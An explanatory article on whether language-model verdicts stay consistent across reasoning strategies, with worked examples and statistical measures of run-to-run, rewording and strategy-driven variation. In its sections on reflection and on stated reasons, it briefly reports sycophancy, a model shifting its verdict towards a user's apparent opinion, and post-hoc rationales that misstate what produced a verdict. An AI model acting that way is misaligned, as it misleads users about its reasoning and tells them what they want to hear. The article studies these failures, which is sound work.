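# Consistency of language-model judgement across reasoning strategies

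## What are a reasoning strategy and a consistent judgement?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. People now ask these programs for judgements as well as facts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) lists triage, policy summaries, content moderation and tutoring among the uses. A reasoning strategy is a procedure for getting an answer from a model. The same model can name its choice at once, write out reasons first, or produce many separate lines of reasoning whose conclusions a program then counts as votes. The final choice is the verdict, and any text that gives reasons for it, whether before or after, is a rationale.

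An engineer usually picks the strategy and may choose it for its cost or speed. If the model's verdict changes with the strategy, that choice also determines which verdict the model gives.

For example, a doctor facing a triage dilemma asks a model which of two patients should get the hospital's only free intensive-care bed. Patient A is 70, arrived first and has a 50% chance of survival with the bed. Patient B is 40, arrived an hour later and has a 70% chance. Neither will survive without the bed.

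### How a model produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. The network passes the text through a stack of layers, then turns the output of the top layer into a probability for every token in the vocabulary (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the answer is complete.

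Sampling means picking the next token at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If z_i is the network's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. Suppose that at T = 1 the token "B" has a probability of 0.6 and "A" has 0.4, which is odds of 3 to 2. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so B comes up 69% of the time. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so B comes up 55% of the time. At T = 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which here is B. This is called greedy decoding.

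So a model that only slightly favours B looks certain of it at temperature 0. High temperatures, by contrast, push a model into tokens it would normally avoid. *Consistency in Language Models*, a survey by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), warns that this can make the model look less consistent than it is in ordinary use.

Chance matters more when the answer is long. The network computes each token from the text before it, so one different word early in a line of reasoning ("arrived" where another run has "survival") can change the reasoning that follows.

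A model's output often varies even at temperature 0. Simon Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of this remaining variation to the load on the server. Computers round their numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service, can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

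Madur put 100 moral scenarios to five models, each with its reasoning mode on and off, and asked every question three times. Three models ran at temperature 0 and the other two at their providers' defaults. Depending on the model and mode, the three verdicts were not all the same on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The model's label for its own ethical framework (utilitarian, deontological and so on) varied more often, on 4 to 22 scenarios.

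### The strategies

The simplest strategy is to answer directly. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of model preferences, ends one version of its prompt by telling the model to respond with only "A" or "B". The model then has no written reasoning to draw on when it gives its verdict.

In the other version the researchers told the model to take its time and reason through the question before giving its letter. The resulting text is called a chain of thought. On the triage question, the model might write that B has the better chance, that A was there first, and that hospitals do not normally ration by age. The network then computes the verdict from input that includes those sentences. *Incoherent Values?* also paired the two prompts with different model settings, one with built-in reasoning off and one with it on, so a difference between the answers could come from the wording, the setting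 or both.

A model can also choose first and give its reasons afterwards. Madur's prompt has the model give the verdict, a yes-or-no judgement and a confidence rating first, then a few sentences of reasoning and a principle. Because the model writes from left to right, the later sentences cannot have influenced the verdict. They may still correctly describe what did, or they may be post-hoc rationalisation, which justifies a verdict already settled by something the text does not mention.

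In reflection, the user gives the model its own first answer and asks it to criticise that answer and, if necessary, revise it. The result depends heavily on how the user words the request. "Check the survival figures again" is fairly neutral, whereas "Are you sure about B?" hints at the answer the user wants. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a shift towards the user's apparent opinion, usually called sycophancy, as a consistency failure in its own right.

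In search, the model writes several possible next steps. A scoring rule, often the same model under another prompt, ranks them, and the software extends the promising ones and abandons the rest. The verdict depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. For example, a rule that rewards attention to survival figures would tend to keep the lines of reasoning that end in B.

Voting can make the output steadier without changing the individual chains of thought. The software samples multiple complete chains, discards the reasoning and returns the most common verdict. If each chain independently has a 60% chance of reaching verdict B, the majority verdict is B 68% of the time with five chains and about 90% of the time with 41.

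Reasoning mode, or thinking mode, is a provider's own setting that makes the model write a chain of thought before it answers. Madur's figures suggest that it varies too much between providers to be treated as a single strategy. He used the lightest setting he judged suitable for each of his five models, and the average length of the reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per question for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. The lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash does not turn reasoning off completely, so for that model he compared very little reasoning with slightly more. Strategies can also overlap. With reasoning mode on, Madur's models wrote one rationale before the verdict and another after it.

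### Five kinds of consistency

Novikova and colleagues found no agreed definition of consistency in the research they surveyed, and some of the definitions contradict each other. Researchers use the term for at least five different comparisons.

The simplest kind of consistency is run-to-run agreement. The doctor asks the model the triage question twenty times, with the same wording and strategy, and gets B nineteen times, so run-to-run agreement is high.

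Next she keeps the facts the same but describes the patients by their chance of dying, 50% for A and 30% for B. If the model switches to A, its judgement is inconsistent under rewording, even if it gave the same answer each time she repeated the original question. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) contains a test like this, in which a doctor chooses between treatments for a deadly disease and the description of one option changes from 100 people saved to 200 people dead. Rewording can also change a model's answer to simple arithmetic. In *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025) give the example of a man who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. One phrasing leads to the correct answer, 11, but another leads to 10, because the chain of thought adds the two cans to the three balls instead of multiplying. The researchers tested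 a range of open models and found that changing the order of the worked examples in the prompt affected the answers least and changing the language affected them most.

Suppose that the model survives the rewording. The doctor goes back to her original text but lets the model reason before it answers, and now it picks A eighteen times in twenty, with a respectable argument about first come, first served. Each strategy agrees with itself almost perfectly, and the two disagree with each other. No number of reruns under one strategy would have brought this to light. (The reverse mistake is also possible: a single changed verdict means little until one knows how often each strategy departs from itself.)

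Consistency between logically related questions may require the answer to change when the question does. If B should get the bed, then the answer to "Which patient should go without it?" has to be A. With a third patient, C, a model that prefers B to A, A to C and C to B has circular preferences. Pres and colleagues use two terms from mathematics to distinguish logical relations from rewording. Rewording calls for invariance, meaning the output stays the same, while logical relations often call for equivariance, meaning the output must change to match the change in the input.

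The last comparison is between the stated reasons and the choice. If the model picks B and writes that only the chance of survival counted, the doctor can swap the patients' ages and leave everything else unchanged. If the verdict moves to A, age did count, and the rationale was not faithful, meaning that it did not reflect what produced the verdict. Novikova and colleagues distinguish this from the stability of explanations. A model could give the same false explanation, word for word, on every run.

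A model can pass several of these tests without judging well. If it always chose B, whatever the content, it would pass the rerun, the rewording and the change of strategy, but fail when the labels on the two patients were swapped.

### Procedure invariance

Psychologists have found the third of these problems, a choice that depends on how one asks for it, in people too. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) studies an example involving gambles. Many people who are offered two bets of similar expected value choose the one with the better chance of winning, but set a higher price on the other, which has the bigger prize. Gamblers playing with their own money at a Las Vegas casino did the same.

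Such people violate procedure invariance. Tversky and colleagues, in the version published as a book chapter in 2006, define this as the principle that strategically equivalent methods of elicitation should yield the same order of preference. For example, someone who prefers bet A to bet B should also demand more money to part with A than to part with B. The 1990 article concludes that the reversals come mainly from failures of this principle, not from circular preferences. People give payoffs more weight when they set a price than when they choose. A companion principle, description invariance, holds that a preference should not depend on how one describes the options. It corresponds to the rewording test.

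Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's wishes and asked for judgements in dollars by two methods. The first was to estimate the most that the person would pay for a given flight, apartment or hotel room. The second was to estimate the change in price that would make the person indifferent between two offers. The difference between the first method's answers for two offers, adjusted for their listed prices, should equal the second method's answer. The two amounts often differed, even when averaged over repeated calls.

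Whether procedure invariance applies to reasoning strategies depends on what counts as "strategically equivalent". Choosing a bet and pricing it are two ways of reporting the same preference, and neither is supposed to improve it, whereas a chain of thought is supposed to improve the answer. If a model gets a sum wrong when it answers immediately and solves it correctly after reasoning, it violates procedure invariance, but the inconsistency is not a problem. That defence isn't readily available in the triage case, because nobody has shown that the reasoned verdict is better. It therefore seems safest to use procedure invariance to test whether the strategy affects the verdict, and to argue separately about whether it should.

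What counts as a failure of consistency also depends on how much of the judgement must stay the same. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 chose a larger, later reward over a smaller, earlier one 16% of the time in the standard format and 34.5% of the time with a chain of thought, so it usually took the earlier reward in both formats. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that book on a customer's behalf, similarly reports that changes of format, especially the addition of reasoning, altered the strength of the models' preferences but not their direction. Such changes are acceptable to someone who needs only the favoured option, but not to someone who wants to know how many dollars an extra amenity is worth.

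### Consistent and correct

None of the five comparisons requires knowing the right answer, so they are easy to run but can't show whether a judgement is correct. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what they call self-consistent errors. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly under greedy decoding, sampled 15 more answers to each at a temperature of 0.5, and picked out those where all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied from run to run became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. These open models are from a past generation, and the trend may not hold for the largest systems today, but it shows that we can't infer that an answer is right just because a model always gives it.

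Inconsistency is more informative than consistency. If a question has one right answer, two conflicting judgements cannot both be correct, so at least one is wrong, though the conflict does not show which. Ford and colleagues apply this reasoning to their dollar judgements. If the person's real preferences fit a single scale, at least one of the two conflicting methods must be getting them wrong. Agreement between the methods would not show that either was right.

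Madur had no answer key for his 100 scenarios and compared verdicts only with one another. In the triage question, a hospital with a written protocol can mark the verdict on the bed as right or wrong by that protocol. Without a protocol, a change from B to A shows that the model has no settled view, but doesn't show which view it should have.

### Other uses of the same words

"Self-consistency" is, confusingly, also the name of the voting strategy. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the strategy, sampling 40 chains of thought for each question and keeping the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The name describes the winning answer, not the model. Voting can help only where the chains disagree, so a large gain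 from it is a sign that the model's single answers vary a good deal.

Other authors use the term for different properties of a model. Tan and colleagues use it to mean that a model gives the same answer on every sample, while Ford and colleagues use it to mean that a model's many judgements fit one scale of value. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) notes that some researchers use it for freedom from logical contradiction. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses it for the rate at which a model applies a concept in the same way when it produces something and when it later evaluates it. Pres and colleagues use it for nearly all of these. A claim that a model is "self-consistent" therefore means little unless the reader knows which things the researchers compared.

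"Internal consistency" causes fewer problems, though its technical meaning is far from the everyday one of an argument that does not contradict itself. Xie and colleagues use it for agreement between the layers of the network. Just before the model gives its answer, they decode a provisional answer from each layer below the top one and calculate the share that match the final answer. If a network has 32 layers and 24 of the 31 lower ones give the same answer as the model's final one, the score is 24/31, or 0.77. The measure requires access to the network's inner workings and does not show whether the model would give the same answer on a second run or with a second strategy. In their tests on true-or-false questions with Llama 2 and Mistral models, wrong answers tended to have lower scores than right ones. Chain of thought made the answers more accurate but lowered the agreement between layers.

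## How is consistency measured?

Suppose that the doctor gives a model four triage questions and asks each one three times, with the same wording and the same strategy.

| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | A |
| 4 | A | A | A |

One verdict out of twelve is inconsistent. Depending on the measure, a researcher could report this as 8%, 17% or 25% inconsistency, or as an agreement score of 0.66 out of 1.

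### Counting changed verdicts

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the verdict differs between two conditions. It is 25% between runs 1 and 3 and zero between runs 1 and 2. The average over all three pairs of runs is 17%, which is the chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree on a randomly chosen question.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses the same term, flip rate, for the share of a question's runs that depart from its most common verdict. That share is a third for question 3 and zero for the others, an average of 8%. Yagubyan studied model judges, which grade or compare the output of other models. Two OpenAI models compared the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, and their average flip rate was 13.6%. Yagubyan concludes that roughly one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun, but this flip rate compares a run with the majority, not with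 another run. If 14% of the runs on a question depart from the majority verdict, two runs disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Flip rates also varied widely between questions, which Yagubyan's average doesn't show. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so judges would probably flip less on easier comparisons. He also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some flips may come from a judge's preference for whichever answer appears first.

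A stricter count requires every verdict on a question to match. Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, call this setwise consistency. Three of the four triage questions pass, which leaves 25% inconsistent. The test gets harder to pass with more runs. If a model gives its usual verdict 95% of the time, two runs will both give that verdict 90% of the time, but eight runs will all give it only 66%. Setwise figures from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

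Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, summarise the spread of verdicts over many rewordings by its entropy. Their sensitivity score is −Σ p ln p / ln C, where p is the average probability of each verdict and C is the number of possible verdicts. It runs from 0, when every rewording gives the same verdict, to 1, when all verdicts are equally common. If 27 of 30 rewordings lead to B and three to A, the score is 0.47, although only a tenth of the verdicts are out of line. (Errica and colleagues reserve the word "consistency" for something else, the similarity between the spreads for two items that belong to the same class.)

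### Correcting for chance

Two sets of verdicts can match often by chance if the model gives the same verdict on most questions. Suppose a model picks B on 90 of 100 triage questions when it answers directly, and also on 90 when it reasons first. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, both would be B on 81% of the questions and both A on 1%, for a match rate of 82%.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, p_o, exceeds the agreement expected by chance, p_e. It is calculated as (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If the two strategies match on 84 of the 100 questions, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each strategy had split its verdicts evenly between A and B, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. Yagubyan's two judges agreed with each other on 76% of the tasks, for a kappa of 0.51.

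*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports kappas from 0.0 to 0.7 between judge prompts that an automatic similarity measure rated almost identical in meaning. Verdicts were no more consistent between the more similar prompts. This is good evidence that wording matters, but a kappa near zero does not by itself show how many verdicts changed. Kappa can be zero when a judge reverses half its verdicts, or when it gives nearly every item the same grade and only occasionally a different one.

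Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of runs and can handle missing verdicts and numerical ratings. Its formula is 1 − D_o/D_e. Here D_o measures how much the verdicts on the same question actually differ, and D_e how much they would differ by chance alone. For the triage table, D_o is the 17% calculated above. D_e is the probability that two verdicts differ when drawn without replacement from all twelve. Eight of the twelve are B and four are A, so D_e is 2 × 8 × 4/(12 × 11), or 48%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.167/0.485, or 0.66.

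Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, used alpha to measure how consistently GPT-3.5 labelled tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey answers. They ran each prompt 30 times, and most of their twelve tasks scored above 0.8, a common threshold for very good agreement. They then used a program to reword the prompts more and more freely. Agreement generally fell, which is unsurprising where the program had garbled the instructions, but on some tasks it fell quickly even when the rewording was mild.

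The correction for chance can also mislead. Suppose the doctor asks 20 questions twice and gets B every time except once. The two runs agree on 95% of the questions, yet alpha is exactly zero, because with only one A among 40 verdicts, chance alone would produce 95% agreement. Alpha correctly shows that these verdicts do not reliably distinguish one case from another. But a doctor who wants to know whether a rerun would change the verdict needs the 95% figure, so studies should report both.

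### Right answers and numerical judgements

When a question has a known right answer, researchers often combine accuracy and consistency in one number. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the probability that all k are right. If each attempt is independently right with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.8 and k = 5, pass@k is 99.97% and pass^k is 33%.

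Pass@k suits work that someone can check, such as a program with a set of tests, where one good attempt is enough. A doctor who acts on every verdict without checking it needs pass^k. Neither figure measures only consistency, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero on both. Researchers must also calculate both figures for each question before averaging. A model that is always right on one question and right 60% of the time on another has an average accuracy of 80%. Its average pass^5 is 54%, but raising the average accuracy to the fifth power would give 33%.

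For numerical judgements, the coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a doctor asks a model five times for a patient's chance of survival and gets 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80%, the standard deviation is 7.9 points and the mean is 70%, so the coefficient is 11%. If she asks for the chance of death instead and gets 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20%, the standard deviation is the same but the mean is 30%, so the coefficient is 26%. The measure works for quantities such as prices, where zero means none and the scale wouldn't be reversed. For ratings from 1 to 5, the standard deviation alone is safer.

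### Omega for model judges

McDonald's omega comes from psychological testing, where it estimates how much of the variation in a total score reflects the one trait that all the test items measure. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, apply it to model judges by treating each rerun as a test item. The formula is

ω = (Σλ_i)² / [(Σλ_i)² + Σθ_ii + 2Σθ_ij],

where the last sum covers each pair of runs once. The loading λ_i measures how strongly run i reflects the judgement that all the runs share, θ_ii is the variance of that run's error, and θ_ij is the covariance between the errors of two runs, which is zero if the errors are independent. For five runs with loadings of 0.7 and error variances of 0.51, omega is 12.25/(12.25 + 2.55), or 0.83.

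Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three small open models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, and repeated this 100 times. At temperatures above 0, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. By the usual rule of thumb, values under 0.5 are unacceptable and 0.7 is the lowest acceptable value. At temperature 0, omega was always 1, but they warn against taking this as proof of reliability.

The values between 0.42 and 0.80 are hard to interpret. Omega describes all the runs together, so it rises with the number of runs: with the loadings in the example above, 100 runs would score 0.99. If the loadings are equal and the errors independent, an omega of 0.70 over 100 runs implies a correlation of only 0.02 between any two runs. The judges are very unlikely to have been that erratic. More likely, a formula built for numerical scores does not suit verdicts given as letters from A to E. On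 one benchmark, one judge's omega even rose with temperature, although more random sampling should normally make reruns agree less. A plain flip rate, reported with alpha, would be easier to interpret.

### Separating the strategy from the noise

None of these measures shows by itself whether a change of strategy has changed the verdict. Showing that requires comparing how much verdicts differ between two strategies with how much they differ between repeated runs of each strategy.

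Suppose a model choosing between A and B on a given question picks A with probability p when it answers directly and with probability q when it reasons first. A direct run and a reasoned run disagree if the first gives A and the second gives B, or the reverse, which happens with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), or p + q − 2pq.

Two direct runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two reasoned runs with probability 2q(1 − q). The mean of these is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the disagreement between the strategies gives

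(p + q − 2pq) − (p − p² + q − q²) = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)².

Excess disagreement is the rate at which two strategies disagree with each other, minus the average rate at which repeated runs of the same strategy disagree. Suppose a model chooses the first of two options with probability 0.8 when it answers directly and 0.6 when it reasons first. A direct run and a reasoned run then disagree 44% of the time. Two direct runs disagree 32% of the time and two reasoned runs 48%, a mean of 40%. Variation between runs therefore accounts for 40 of the 44 percentage points, and the difference in strategy accounts for the other 4. With more than two options, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between the two strategies' probabilities for each option.

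A study that takes one run per condition sees only the 44%. It would see the same figure, on average, if the strategies had no effect at all and both picked A 67% of the time. It would also see 44% if the model gave completely stable verdicts and the change of strategy reversed them on 44 questions in every 100. The excess is 4 points in the original example, zero if the strategies are identical and 44 points if the verdicts are stable. A second run of each condition on every question would be enough to distinguish these cases, given enough questions. (With 100 questions, the standard error of a 44% flip rate is about 5 points, so an excess of 4 would be lost in it.)

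Single runs are enough to detect that a strategy has shifted the model's choices on average, for example when the share of A verdicts over a thousand questions falls from 80% to 60%. However, they cannot show how many individual verdicts the strategy changed. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty illustrate the risk of relying on a single run. When they repeated a comparison of three judges 100 times, changing only the random seed, the agreement between the judges ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, although half of the results lay between 0.40 and 0.47.

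Running everything at temperature 0 removes most of the run noise, but it can exaggerate a small difference between two conditions. Suppose a model answers A or B with a single token, and the probability of A is 0.51 under one prompt and 0.49 under another. At temperature 0, the model always answers A under the first prompt and B under the second. Under ordinary sampling, the rate of disagreement between the two prompts is only 0.0004 higher than the rate between repeated runs of the same prompt.

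Excess disagreement is the square of the change in the probability of A, so it is smaller than the change itself. If the probability of A is 0.8 under one strategy and 0.6 under another, the change is 20 points but the excess disagreement is only 4 points. The most common verdict may not change either, and in this example it is A under both strategies.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, used this kind of correction to test whether rewording an instruction changes the verdicts of 25 model judges. Each judge saw each of 880 items four times, twice under each of two wordings. The researchers compared the agreement between wordings with the agreement between identical prompts. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the threshold they had set for a meaningful effect. The loss was largest when the judges rated the coherence of a summary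 from 1 to 5.

Bellibatlu and colleagues point out a weakness in the subtraction. If a judge picks A half the time under one wording, the excess cannot exceed 0.25, because q can't be more than 0.5 away from p. If it always picks A, the excess can reach 1. A noisy judge can therefore look insensitive to wording merely because its excess has a lower maximum. The researchers do not interpret results for judges whose repeated answers agree less than 90% of the time.

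Kang and colleagues ran a similar control on people. Three participants answered true-or-false questions in eight formats that differed only in spaces and capital letters, and then answered questions eight times in one format. One participant was inconsistent on 16% of the questions across formats and on 24% when the format stayed the same, so inattention is a better explanation than sensitivity to formatting.

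Other researchers make the same separation using variances. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of a model's scores into a part from differences between questions and a part from repeated sampling on the same question. *Brittlebench* (2026) adds a third part for the prompt. Its main analysis uses only the question and the prompt, so it treats the prompt figure as an upper bound that may include run noise. Error incoherence, the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between runs, is based on the same division.

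In the example with p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, if A is coded as 1, B as 0 and each strategy gets half the runs, the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.20 is run noise and 0.01 is due to the strategy. Averaging 20 runs per strategy reduces the run noise to 0.01 but doesn't change the variance due to the strategy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states the general rule that averaging over more questions, wordings or runs reduces the error from each, but the effect of a chosen model, temperature or scoring method remains unless the study also averages over several of those. Likewise, the effect of a chosen reasoning strategy remains unless the study averages over several strategies.

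The share of variance due to sampling noise depends greatly on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to repeated sampling and 36% to the prompt. For the number of ideas, sampling accounts for 34% and the prompt for only 4%. Someone who compares two prompts using one sample from each could easily mistake noise for an effect of the prompt, especially when counting ideas.

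### Asking which answers are wrong

Another test reverses the question, as when a doctor asks which patient should go without the bed instead of which should get it. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, gave six models a problem with a list of candidate answers and asked in one prompt which were correct and in another which were incorrect. In one example, the problem was to find the largest integer n for which 101n² is at most 10,000. GPT-4 correctly chose option C (9), but when asked which options were incorrect, it listed C, D and E.

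Ahn and Yin score a pair of replies by comparing the options that the model called correct with the options that it did not call incorrect. They measure the overlap with F1, which is twice the number of shared options divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. The inconsistency score is 1 − F1. In the GPT-4 example, the sets are {C} and {A, B}, which share no options, so the score is 1, or 100%. If the model had listed A, B and D as incorrect, the sets would be {C} and {C, E}, F1 would be 2/3 and the score would be 33%.

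Averaged over three sets of mathematical and scientific problems, the inconsistency scores ranged from 40% for GPT-4 to 80% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The scores hardly changed when Ahn and Yin repeated the prompts, and rewording the prompts usually changed them by only a few points. GPT-4's score on one set fell when the prompt included either the reasoning behind each candidate answer or a reminder of what "incorrect" means. Difficulty with negation probably explains part of the inconsistency, since the models with high scores also tended to do badly on a separate test of negation.

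The models that contradicted themselves most under reversal were not the ones that varied most between reruns or rewordings. GPT-4 contradicted itself least under reversal but varied more than most of the open models on the other two tests, while Llama 3 and Falcon showed the opposite pattern. Run-to-run agreement therefore can't stand in for logical consistency, just as it can't rule out circular preferences. The result is weak evidence that the kinds of inconsistency are unrelated, because it comes from only six models and one set of problems. It is weakened further because Ahn and Yin found that the open models often returned no valid answer, and five empty replies count as perfect agreement.

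The reversal score can be misleading when replies are incomplete. Suppose a model names C as correct and, when asked for the incorrect options, names only A. The two statements do not conflict, but the scoring treats B, C, D and E as endorsed, and the result is 60%. Ahn and Yin argue that leaving an option off the list implies that it is correct. That is reasonable for a model that follows instructions well, but a weaker model's high score may partly reflect a failure to list every incorrect option.

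### When the scoring method creates the inconsistency

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers scored the answers. One common method searches the reply for exact wording, so it marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. Another ignores the written reply and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. A new prompt can change either result without changing what the model would answer.

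One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, scoring the replies both by older methods and with a model judge that was given the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. On the mathematics benchmark, where the older scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods were about equally stable.

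Bellibatlu and colleagues reply to Hua that replacing the scoring program with a model judge leaves open how much the judge's own verdicts depend on wording. This objection has limited force here, because checking a reply against a known answer is much easier than choosing the better of two good essays. When Schroeder and Wood-Doughty gave their judges the right answer and asked only for "correct" or "incorrect", omega rose to 0.99. Hua and colleagues also got nearly the same results with a second judge, and human markers largely agreed with the first.

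A more serious problem is that stable accuracy does not imply stable answers. Two templates can each lead to 80 right answers out of 100 and still differ on up to 40 questions, if the errors fall in different places. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions, and on 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Requiring twelve results to match is strict. If every question were equally unstable, a 2.6% chance of departing from the usual result under each template would be enough to produce the 73%. Still, whether the model was right depended on the template for about a quarter of the questions, even after people had removed the scoring errors.

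Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with greedy decoding, changing only the spaces and capital letters around the question and the answer field, in eight combinations. On four of their five datasets, the model's answer changed at least once on 0 to 13% of the questions, depending on the dataset and the prompting method. They did not rerun identical prompts on GPT-4o as a control, so some of these changes could be the variation that remains at temperature 0. Yagubyan reduced that risk by running each prompt 20 times and comparing the majority verdicts. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, though he tested only ten questions.

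Hua and colleagues are therefore right about the large swings in benchmark accuracy, but their results do not show that individual answers no longer depend on the prompt. Their remedy also requires an answer key, which the triage question lacks. Scoring errors are less likely anyway when the verdict must be "A" or "B", provided that researchers count unusable replies separately. When Barrie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to sort survey answers into numbered categories, agreement between runs was much higher after they removed replies in the wrong format, such as a sentence about the environment where the prompt required the number 40.

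## Does a model repeat its answer when it reasons the same way again?

How often a model changes its verdict when the prompt and strategy stay the same depends heavily on the model and the task. Madur's models rarely changed their verdicts on moral scenarios. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports similar stability in two small open models that scored the same responses three times. One gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and the other for 92.3%.

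Other tasks produce far more variation. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested models on diagnosing the causes of faults in computer systems, running each method three times. With Luna, the weaker of two models, each method solved 32 to 36% of cases in some runs but not all. With Sol, the stronger model, the share was 7 to 8%. The models differed by only 2 to 7 percentage points in the share of cases they solved at least once, so Sol's main advantage was repeating its successes.

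### Why identical requests get different answers

Sampling is the obvious cause of differing answers, and users cannot always switch it off. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, for example, have no temperature setting (*Confidently Wrong*, 2026). In models that do, setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness but not the rounding errors.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rounding problem by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Just above 1, BF16 can represent numbers only in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then changes nothing. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both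 orders give the same total.

A network computes a huge number of sums for every token. To save time, the processor splits a long sum into blocks, adds up each block and combines the subtotals. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the programs that do this, called kernels, split the work differently depending on the size of the input. The input is the whole batch of requests, so the batch size affects the rounding.

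In the analysis that Willison quotes, Thinking Machines Lab argues that another common explanation, a race between processor cores, is not the main cause. The lab says that a typical pass through the network usually contains no addition whose order depends on which core finishes first. It also predicts that the problem will occur on servers without graphics processors. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

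Researchers at the lab tested their explanation by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's community forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts with the standard software and only one with the new kernels. This is strong evidence about the cause, but we can learn little from it about verdicts, since 80 different texts can all reach the same conclusion.

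Rounding errors change a token's probability most when that probability is near 50%. If an error shifts the token's raw score by a small amount δ, its probability p changes by roughly p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 points, while a probability of 99% moves by 0.1 points. Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) fit this formula. Across several models and processors, the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0% or 100% and significant between 20% and 80%. This variation also affects text sampled at higher temperatures, because the software uses these probabilities to draw each token.

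Yuan and colleagues give an example of two runs that diverged at a single word. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word, so it chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

Longer chains of thought are more likely to diverge because rounding has more chances to change a token. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, an answer of 300 tokens has a 3% chance of diverging somewhere, while one of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two leading tokens were often almost equally likely in reasoning models, so a small rounding difference can more easily change which one is chosen.

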